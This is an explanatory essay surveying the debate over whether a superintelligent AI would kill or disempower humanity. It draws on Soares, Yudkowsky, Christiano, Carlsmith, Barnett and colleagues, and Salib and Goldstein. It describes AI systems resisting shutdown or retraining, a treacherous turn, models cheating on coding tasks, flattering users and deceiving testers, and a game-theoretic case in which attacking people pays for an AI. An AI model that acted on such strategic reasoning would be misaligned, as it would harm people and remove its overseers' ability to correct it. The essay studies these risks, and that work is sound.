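In his post, Soares asks why an indifferent AI would bother to kill people when it could mine asteroids instead. He answers that it could do both. Living things contain energy that it could use, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another that could rival it. He concedes that people still keep horses, but points out that their number fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that many of those left survive because somebody enjoys having them around.

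Yudkowsky also doesn't expect trade to protect people, since an AI that could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this compares trading with not trading, and doesn't show that trading with somebody is more profitable than taking their land.

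Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, not 99%, and thought Soares had not explained why it was even above 1%. He estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought sparing them would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable while it built its industry.

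Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for or against their survival would matter more than the resources. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilization that made it. Another commenter answered the point about rivals by arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

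Christiano still believed AI might kill people, but he thought each of three other causes was more likely than pure indifference. People might die in a war between AIs, in which a few days' delay could be decisive. A fairly weak AI might kill people to secure its takeover. An AI might also have some preference that conflicted with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre.

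Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what an AI would do if it didn't care about people at all. He thinks that getting an AI to care about them even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But he expects it would build an improved version of whatever it liked, as dog breeders have done, and he counts that as killing the originals.

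In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that the solar system is big enough for a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone. The Earth catches about 0.000000045% of the sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. If he did send it, he would do so because he wanted to, and his wealth would explain very little. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for fewer than three billion of them, and any particular thing would almost certainly not be among them.

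This defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, which is all Yudkowsky says he is trying to do. It doesn't defeat Christiano's argument, because Christiano agrees that an AI would have to want to give the gift and thinks one might. An AI that had learned from people's writing and spent its early life working for them would not see them as a random cause. They would be more like Arnault's old neighbours, whom he might help or resent. Whether training would leave an AI with a small, lasting concern for actual people depends on how the training generalizes, and neither side has a theory that predicts this.

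### What the argument still assumes about motives

Yudkowsky is right that harm doesn't require hatred. We can also see why an AI might resist being switched off without knowing whether it wants to win at chess or compute digits of pi. But the forecast of harm still depends on several assumptions about what the AI wants. It must have goals about the future that it could always achieve better with more resources. It must also have no firm rule against harming people, and care too little about them to give up what sparing them would require.

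How precisely we need to know an AI's motives to predict whether it would spare people depends on how much of its resources sparing them would take. If it took half, only a strong concern for people would save them, so a rough idea of the AI's motives would be enough to predict the result. If it took a billionth, even a tiny concern might save them, and anyone confidently predicting extinction would have to rule that out.

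The argument gives more reason to expect that people would lose control than that they would all die. For an AI with an open-ended goal, letting people switch it off could mean giving up nearly everything it wants. A slight fondness for people would not be enough to make it agree to that, though it might be enough to make it leave them alive.

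## Are alien motives dangerous in themselves?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give a superintelligence alien motives, meaning drives that match no ordinary human drive. They do not expect it to have any lasting concern for actual people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith replies that they may well be right about the motives, but that alien motives are not enough to make an AI deadly.

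### Many drives behind one behaviour

Training adjusts an AI based on its behavior, and different drives can produce the same behavior. Suppose a company rewards its assistant whenever a customer says thank you. The assistant might come to care about solving customers' problems or about getting thank-you messages. As long as it can only get thanked by solving problems, nobody can tell which it cares about. If it later learns to send messages from customers' accounts, an assistant that cares about solving problems will keep doing so, while one that cares about thank-you messages will spend its time sending them to itself.

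In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's friendliness as the current balance of many inner forces pushing in different directions. New circumstances could upset that balance.

Their best-known illustration comes from evolution. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells it, prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Natural selection gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories, which led to much the same meals as long as sweet things were fruit and honey. Chemists later made sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. An AI might similarly acquire a preference that leads to helpful behaviour in training. Once it had more power, it might satisfy that preference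 best with something quite unlike human flourishing.

New options matter so much to the argument because a superintelligence would have so many of them. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, just as almost everything in a supermarket would have been for a prehistoric human. They also quote Stuart Russell's mathematical point that when a system optimizes a quantity that depends on only some of the things it controls, it often pushes the others to extreme values. For example, an AI might run a factory with the sole goal of maximizing output. If each extra litre of river water adds a little to output, the plan that maximizes output takes the whole river.

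*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The first claim means the motives are unknowable in practice, but the second is still a forecast about them. It requires that nearly every drive training might produce would be bad for people if a superintelligence acted on it.

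Falk Lieder, commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, thought the sweetener was predictable. That depends on what the forecaster knew. Someone who knew only that natural selection favoured energy-rich food would have expected people to want energy, but someone who had found out that people liked sweetness for its own sake could have guessed that they would one day make it without the calories. The example therefore shows that developers need to know an AI's drives as well as what they rewarded, but it doesn't show that they can't discover those drives.

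### What developers can do that evolution could not

Natural selection resembles gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that developers use to train models, in one important respect. Both repeatedly change something inside a system according to how well the system does, without writing a motive into it directly.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, however, compares developers to dog breeders, because developers choose what their models learn from. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the breeds that do are mostly ones people bred for aggression. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't settle what a superintelligent dog would do, since it might replace humanity with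 owners who loved it more and played with it longer.

Quintin Pope objected in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that developers can also aim at concepts an AI already has. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty from human text before anyone trains it to be honest, so developers at least have a concept to attach its motives to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue a particular concept, even if it has a good concept of goodness.

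Barnett and his co-authors, founders of the AI company Mechanize, also object that gradient descent is more precise than natural selection. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genes that build it, while gradient descent changes every connection in a network directly. They think gradient descent is closer to how a person learns. For example, a child who grows up where everybody considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

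In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same difference. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and has to build a whole brain, so it has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people really care about honesty was a compact way to make them seem honest. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need of that shortcut and may produce an AI that seems honest without caring about honesty.

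Finer control helps developers get the behaviour they reward, but more storage capacity gives them less reason to infer a simple motive from that behaviour. Which effect is stronger depends on generalization, and we can't determine that from the number of letters in a genome.

Developers can also test a model, see what went wrong and train it again. Barnett and colleagues credit this process with making OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the process stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because its alignment then has to hold on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates the time before an AI is that powerful from the time after. They expect AIs to spend time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, when people can still correct mistakes.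 Gradual progress would be a good reason to expect warnings, but an AI could still behave well only until it was strong enough to take over, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

### How human are a model's concepts and values?

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model on an enormous amount of human writing isn't reason enough to expect human motives, because the model can learn to predict kind people without becoming kind. As an analogy, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say next. She may become very good at it, but she won't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse.

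The actress example shows that predicting someone doesn't require being like them. It is less convincing for values than for drunkenness, because being kind, unlike being drunk, wouldn't make her any worse at predicting unkind people. After a model learns to predict people, companies also reward it for playing one helpful character, which is more like giving the actress the same part every day for years. Yudkowsky and Soares say someone would still have to show that she comes to resemble the part.

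Researchers can measure how closely a model's concepts resemble people's. In one common test, people see pictures of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The THINGS database holds 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes how to give a model the same test. The researchers feed it the pictures, find the two it represents most similarly, and count the third as its choice. They check how often its choices match the human answers, using 100 random samples of 10,000 answers each. A model that guessed would match a third of the time.

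An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), gave GPT-3 a verbal version of the test and used its answers to draw a map on which similar concepts lie close together. Distances on this map accounted for 80% of the variation in distances on a map drawn from people's answers to the same test. The figure was 82% for a map based on the features people listed for each concept, and 69% for one based on people's ratings of pairs. But maps of GPT-3's concepts drawn from different tasks agreed with one another less than people's did, so the meaning a word seemed to have for GPT-3 depended more on the task.

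GPT-3 is very old by the field's standards, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found more stable concepts in later models that had learned only by predicting text. When these models had to infer a concept from its context, their internal representations converged on a shared structure regardless of the context. That structure predicted people's judgments and closely matched patterns of human brain activity.

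This is good evidence that a model's concepts need not be alien just because its hardware is. It is much weaker evidence about the model's values, because two minds can share a concept without sharing values. A swindler, for example, has the same concept of honesty as his victims and uses it to work out how to deceive them.

On values, both sides argue mostly from how models misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case as signs of alien drives, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and another that flattered its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues call all of this "distinctly human, not alien". They point out that even the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" was imitating a real person. Carlsmith thinks the models that deceived people or resisted being switched off mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. But he found some models'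 written reasoning in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research creepy enough to suggest a strange mind.

The list doesn't settle the matter, because behaviour that looks human can have a non-human cause. A student usually cheats to get the grade, while a model may cheat to please its user or because it has a non-human drive to make tests pass.

### Refusing to do harm without being human

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published his reply, uses "human-like" in an unusual sense. He means that an AI's motives follow concepts that people would recognise. An AI that wanted to maximize paperclips, exactly as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives in this sense, though no human wants that. He restates the book's argument as follows:

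1. Present methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of alien drives.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build one with present methods, it will create a world that humans would find worthless.

He isn't sure of the first step but accepts it for the sake of argument. He also accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term outcome extremely hard would need almost exactly the right values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent day.

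But the same reasoning implies that an AI with perfect values would take over too, because it could run the world better than people do. The AI takes over because it pursues a long-term outcome without limit, and strange values only make the result worse. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers should build an AI that follows instructions and refuses any option that involves deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks they shouldn't try to build one that they would trust to run the world.

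This kind of refusal concerns the action itself, not its results. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether each possible action is a lie. It isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world, so it won't lie now even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, it would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could then obey no more instructions.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to have ambitions anyway. They argue that among many complicated preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports this if the preferences are numerous and independent. With 100 of them, each with a 3% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 95%.

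Carlsmith replies that an open-ended preference gives an AI a reason to seize power, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The AI might be fairly content with what it can get by permitted means, strongly averse to the methods a takeover would require, or afraid of what would happen if it failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so any benefit would be reason enough. His reply is good for AIs that people can still restrict. Those are the ones he mainly has in mind, and he hopes to use them to work out how to make their successors safe. The reply is weaker for a superintelligence, which might have little to fear from failure.

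### The comparison with image classifiers

Carlsmith's main evidence that an alien basis can support reliable behaviour comes from programs that sort pictures. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so that a program no longer recognises it but a person easily does, so the program evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do. It can still be reliable enough to use on ordinary photographs, including ones unlike those in its training. Carlsmith compares finding the cat pictures in a pile and choosing one with finding the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and choosing one. He sees no obvious reason why the second task should generalize much worse than the first, as long as the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't deceiving anyone.

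He makes the same point with an invented word, "schmonesty". Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about schmonesty, which led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in certain cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and then does something catastrophic. Honest people also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we don't take that as a sign that one of them will commit fraud.

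How much the difference matters depends on what the AI does with the concept. To recognise a cat in a new photograph, a program needs only a rough match with the human idea of a cat. To produce the most catlike image possible, it would need a much closer match, because it would search for the highest-scoring image, even if that image scored highest because of a mistake in the program's idea of a cat. Carlsmith thinks refusal is more like recognising cats. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action.

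The comparison has a weak point because an AI, unlike a photograph, can search for options that get past the filter. Suppose an AI's refusals catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. That may be good enough if the AI rarely considers a harmful plan. But if it searches hard for a way to make money and considers 10,000 harmful plans, its refusals will almost certainly miss some. If the misses are independent, the chance that the refusals catch all 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

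Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour". He points out that even an AI with thoroughly human rules could look for a way to take over without breaking them. Giving the rules more weight doesn't solve this and creates another problem. An AI that put infinite weight on never lying might become obsessed with reducing the tiny chance that something it said would count as a lie.

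He also disputes the claim that a superintelligence would always be operating far outside its training. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it any. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the dangerous cases looked just like the ones they checked. Both plans require people to judge work better than their own, and he expects them to need help from other AIs to do that.

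Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and that they are one way an AI might come to deceive its developers. He also accepts that an AI that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than a program that sorts photographs. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to take power. If people have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some other way of building AI. His argument therefore counters the inference that an alien superintelligence would certainly be fatal, but it doesn't show that one would be safe.

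### Human motives can be dangerous too

Even if researchers could give a superintelligence thoroughly human motives, people would still have reason to worry. Humans can be ambitious and resentful, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that their brains often reward them for lying, stealing and abusing others. Most people do limited harm, partly because they need other people and are not much stronger than them. A superintelligence might have neither limit. A reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* expected a high risk of disaster even from a single superintelligent human, who would have preferences that other people did not share, probably selfish ones.

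Barnett and colleagues argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, they should also accept a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people. This may be a fair reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but anyone who wouldn't trust a superhuman person can reject both the enhancement and the AI.

Evolution does not reliably produce kindness either. Lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions to have more of their own. *The Selfish Machine* notes that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Carlsmith adds that the usual argument for needing exactly the right values would also apply to small differences between people's values, or between one person's values now and in 20 years. The same worry applies to future generations, and Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat changes in human values as minor.

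Developers don't have to copy the whole range of human motives, since they choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests they could reward better behaviour than people manage. Carlsmith thinks some of the characters models now play may already be closer to certain ideals of virtue than many people are, though this doesn't prove that the models themselves are virtuous.

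### Evidence that would favour each side

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's theory can be made to fit anything a present model does. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because people know far more about why colleagues bake than about why models are helpful. Carlsmith's version is harder to answer. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

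Both sides expect AIs to behave well in ordinary cases, so such behaviour can't show which side is right. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that unusual cases distinguish real helpfulness from drives that merely coincide with it. Carlsmith also wants developers to study how models behave far from their training, so the two sides largely agree on which cases to examine.

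Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if a carefully trained model had a lasting aim that no person would recognise, and dropped its refusals when a new ability let it pursue that aim. It would also gain support if refusals became less reliable each time models became more capable. As of November 2025, Carlsmith knew of no AI that had reasoned in private that it should scheme because humans would see no value in the world it most wanted.

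Carlsmith's view would gain support if refusals learned in one set of situations held in very different ones, including after a model had gained new abilities. It would also gain support if failures made the model odd or useless rather than power-seeking. Developers would have to keep some tests for this out of training, or passing would show only that the model had practised them.

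## Could a machine come to be hostile in the full sense?

An AI with alien drives could destroy people without wanting to harm them or treating them as enemies, but a machine might also become hostile in any of four ways. It could feel hatred. It could have harming people as a final goal, whether or not it felt anything. It could treat people as opponents because it expected them to block its plans. It could also play a hostile character, as a language model does when it writes a villain's lines.

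| Kind of hostility | What would have to be true of the AI | What could produce it | Needs consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt hatred | It has experiences, including the feeling of wanting somebody harmed | Unknown, because nobody knows what makes a system conscious | Yes |
| A final goal of harm | It counts people's losses as gains for their own sake | Training that rewards hurting rivals, imitation of human revenge, or deliberate design | No |
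| Strategic hostility | Its goals conflict with people's, it can foresee their moves, and it might win | Expecting people to shut it down or retrain it | No |
| Acted hostility | It produces the words and actions of a hostile character | Human writing about such characters, and a prompt or further training that brings one out | No |

Each kind of hostility calls for a different remedy. People can offer a strategic opponent a better deal, but no deal that leaves people well off will satisfy an AI that wants them to suffer.

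### What hatred does for humans

In biology, spite means harming another individual at a cost to oneself. Natural selection ought to weed it out, but the biologist W. D. Hamilton found an exception in 1970. A gene can spread by making its carriers harm individuals who are unlikely to share it, if this helps others who are more likely to. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* gives the condition as

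$$-C + R \times B > 0$$

$C$ is the reproductive success the attacker loses, and $B$ is the change in the victim's, which is negative for harm. $R$ is their relatedness, which is negative if the victim is genetically less similar to the attacker than those who benefit from the victim's loss. Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit and the victim loses 10. If $R$ is −0.2, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so the gene spreads. But if the attacker harms others at random, $R$ is zero and the sum is −1, so indiscriminate spite cannot evolve this way.

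Clear cases of spite among animals are extraordinarily rare, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, yet people are surprisingly willing to pay to harm each other. Hamilton's rule probably doesn't explain most of this willingness. Psychologists have looked instead at what anger and hatred do for the person who feels them.

The psychologist Aaron Sell thinks anger is a way of bargaining. Everyone gives other people's welfare some weight compared with their own. A man who gives his neighbour's welfare a weight of one half will accept a loss of 2 to the neighbour for a gain of 1 to himself, but not a loss of 9 for a gain of 4. The neighbour gets angry when he discovers that the weight is lower than he expected, and his anger pushes the man to raise it. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) reports 23 experiments that tested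 this theory across six cultures, including a group of foragers in the Ecuadorian Amazon. People judged that anger would be greater if the harm was large, if the offender gained little from it, or if the offender knew whom he was harming. The theory also explains why an apology can end a quarrel without compensation.

Sell, Scrivner and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutralization Theory of Hatred* that hatred evolved to solve a different problem, that of people whose existence harmed the hater. Bargaining with such people for more consideration would be pointless. Instead, the hater gives their welfare negative weight, counting their losses as gains, and tries to avoid, weaken or kill them.

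A later study asked 725 people in the United States and Britain to think either of somebody they were very angry with but did not hate, or of the person they hated most. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger* that the angry people mostly wanted to talk and get an apology. Those thinking of someone they hated wanted to hurt that person or never speak to them again, even if avoiding them had serious drawbacks. This is good evidence that anger and hatred differ, though it relies on what people say they want. It is weaker evidence about why either one evolved.

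A machine could have a negative weight without feeling anything, because the weight is only a number in a calculation. Even in humans, UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* describes anger as a "nonconscious bargaining system". Whether a machine could also feel hatred depends on what produces consciousness. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that some theories tie consciousness to how information flows through a mind, which a computer might copy, while others tie it to physical effects in living brains. Nobody yet knows which is right. A negative weight would be dangerous with or without the feeling, so the answer matters less for people's safety than it seems.

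### Could training produce spite?

Training might select for something like hatred in an AI, even though an AI does not inherit hatred. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

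Competition between agents is the closest parallel to natural selection. Suppose two AIs are gathering apples in a simulated world, and one has 10 while the other has 11. The first can give up one apple to destroy three of its rival's, which would leave it ahead by 9 to 8. This is a mistake if the developers reward each AI for the apples it ends up with, but it is the winning move if they keep whichever AI has more and discard the other. A biologist might call the move selfish, because it improves the AI's chances of being kept. But over many rounds the AI could learn to value its rivals' losses for their own sake, much as people came to like sugar.

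Spite might also benefit an AI by changing how others treat it. If an AI will fight even when it would lose less by giving in, others may fear it and let it have its way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, so it helps to be known as someone who would rather crash.

An AI could also learn revenge by copying people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Or it could learn a sensible policy of punishment that goes wrong in new situations. Macé and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate until somebody cheats, and then to punish the cheater forever. Because the threat works, nobody cheats during training, so the agents never carry out the punishment and training never corrects its harshness. They might then punish the first real cheater very harshly.

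Spite can also spread without genes. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) showed that members of a population can come to harm others even when doing so also harms themselves, if their behaviour and their connections to one another change together. Spite might spread in a similar way among AI agents that learn from each other, though their behaviour would be far more complicated.

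Ordinary language model training offers less opportunity for this. A grader may rank several answers, but one answer can't interfere with the others. So for now, models seem more likely to become hostile by copying human revenge. Competition would matter more if companies trained agents to fight over resources in a shared environment.

Macé and colleagues offer hypotheses about spite, not experiments that produced it, and they leave open how far normal AI development would favour it. They suggest that developers reward agents for absolute instead of relative performance, leave out games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filter vengeful examples from the training data. They are not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose alignment had already failed. The measures could also put an AI at a disadvantage, because rivals might offer it worse terms if they knew it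 would not take revenge.

People could also make an AI hostile on purpose. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers this possibility the strongest argument against dismissing the risk from AI.

### Playing a hostile character

Acted hostility requires much less than spite, because a language model can already act out many characters. A user's request, or further training with an unexpected side effect, can be enough to bring out a hostile one. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes research on how a model's persona can unexpectedly develop traits that the researchers call "evil".

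An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't kill anybody, because he has a life and aims outside the part. A language model playing a hostile character may have no such aims. If it can only write messages, it can still frighten or manipulate people. If it also controls a bank account or a laboratory, it may do what the character would do, and the harm will be no less because the model was playing a part. A performance is usually easier to stop, however, since a new prompt may be enough to change the character. That would not work if training had made the hostile character the model's normal one.

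### Why each side might attack first

Strategic hostility doesn't require feelings or a hostile character. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to explain how it could arise between people and AIs that have no wish to hurt each other. The AIs they consider can anticipate what people will do and have goals that partly conflict with people's. These AIs are also moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control them but might defeat them in a war.

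An AI company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The law treats the AI as property, so the police and the courts would support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and its opponents would include anyone who sides with the company, possibly all of humanity. A limited attack would be dangerous for the AI, because if it killed only the chief executive, everyone else would retaliate.

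Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to two players and two moves. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. For people, shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The numbers show how much each side gets of what it wants:

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
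| **AIs ignore people** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

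Only the order of the numbers matters. That order depends on the assumptions that the winner can take the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that striking first is better than defending, and that a war between two attackers is the most destructive of all. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better.

Salib and Goldstein's game also leaves out any reluctance to attack. Suppose an AI disliked attacking people so much that doing so lowered its payoff by 2,500. Attacking peaceful people would then give it 2,500 instead of 5,000, less than the 3,000 it gets by leaving them alone. If people attacked, it would do better to accept defeat than to fight back. Carlsmith hopes developers can build this kind of AI, while Salib and Goldstein ask what to do if developers build one without that reluctance.

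### How contracts might make peace pay

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A law against deleting them might help a little. Suppose people still made the AIs work for them, but treated them well enough that obedient AIs got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

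But this peace is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to keep them from fighting. That would leave people with less than 3,000, so they would no longer gain from the arrangement. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people could profit by breaking it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But an AI might make a small bargain, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated.

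In their example, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, whereas trade can continue until, after 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by keeping the peace. As evidence that something like this happens among humans, they cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today.

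Contracts would not remove the danger completely. Even when trade would bring greater benefits than conquest, an AI that expects people to attack will still do better by attacking them too. Peace therefore depends on each side believing that the other wants it. Salib and Goldstein think passing the law would also help with this, because it would publicly signal that people intended to trade.

Their arithmetic also depends on the players being patient. They write that if the players valued later trades less than earlier ones, peace would generally just need more trades, but this is true only if the difference is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so a successful attack is worth more. The same is true if there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship will end, for example because the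 company replaces the AI. Larger trades would solve the problem, but the model doesn't show how large real trades would be.

The model also fixes the reward for conquest at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have traded. In practice, trade would make both sides richer, and the wealth people had accumulated would add to that reward.

Spite would make peace harder still. If an AI counted every gain to people as an equal loss to itself, a trade that gave each side 3 would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 to it, and no number of such trades would be worth as much to it as an attack. Rights might therefore restrain an AI that is hostile for strategic reasons, but not one that is hostile out of spite.

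### When the stronger side no longer needs to trade

A superintelligence might be too powerful for this solution to work. Salib and Goldstein give another example of how the destruction caused by war leaves room for a bargain. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to get 40% by fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more.

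Now suppose that the AI has a 99% chance of winning and that the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The AI can expect to get about 98% by fighting, so it will accept peace only if people keep less than 2%. People could live very well on 2% of the world's resources, and even better on 2% of the solar system's. But the share they could keep shrinks as the AI gets stronger, and an AI that was certain to win without any resources being destroyed would have no reason to leave them anything.

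A machine might still want people's work. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, because people don't need chips to live. The advantage of hiring people does not disappear just because the AI becomes more intelligent.

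Whether an AI would gain from harming people depends on what it is short of. People need energy, so an AI that was short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein accept. An AI might also design robots that could do people's work using fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive. Yudkowsky's objection that an AI may gain less from trade than from conquest applies here too.

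Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to ignore the losses from war and the gains from trade. If the first AIs people consider for rights are that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They doubt that superintelligence alone would make an AI that strong, because a superintelligent AI would still face shortages and people might destroy what it wanted to capture. Their proposal to give AIs rights is therefore most promising while AIs are roughly as capable as people. It could give people time to learn more about the AIs' dispositions, but it could also make the AIs richer and more powerful, so they would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

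### Would better treatment prevent hostility?

If people's own behaviour can make an AI hostile, they might prevent this by treating it better. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that people should align themselves with the needs of intelligent machines, as well as aligning the machines with human needs. He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the way people exploit AI, even if machines never think as people do. He hopes that a different approach could help people and machines share the world.

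*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes the narrower proposal of giving an AI some of the unintended things it wants when they take few resources to provide. Refusing them would needlessly turn a possible partner into an opponent. For example, if an AI mainly wants high scores from its grader, developers could give it those scores as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, and as long as this doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

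One reply is that grievance is a human trait. If Sell is right, people resent bad treatment because their ancestors gained from demanding better, so a machine with a different history need not resent anything. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about revenge.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a mistreated AI would be angry. But in Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI fights because people plan to shut it down, and it would fight even if it couldn't feel resentment. A language model may also have learned from human writing how mistreated servants behave, and might act the same way without feeling wronged. And if an AI can suffer, people have a moral reason to treat it well even if it would never retaliate.

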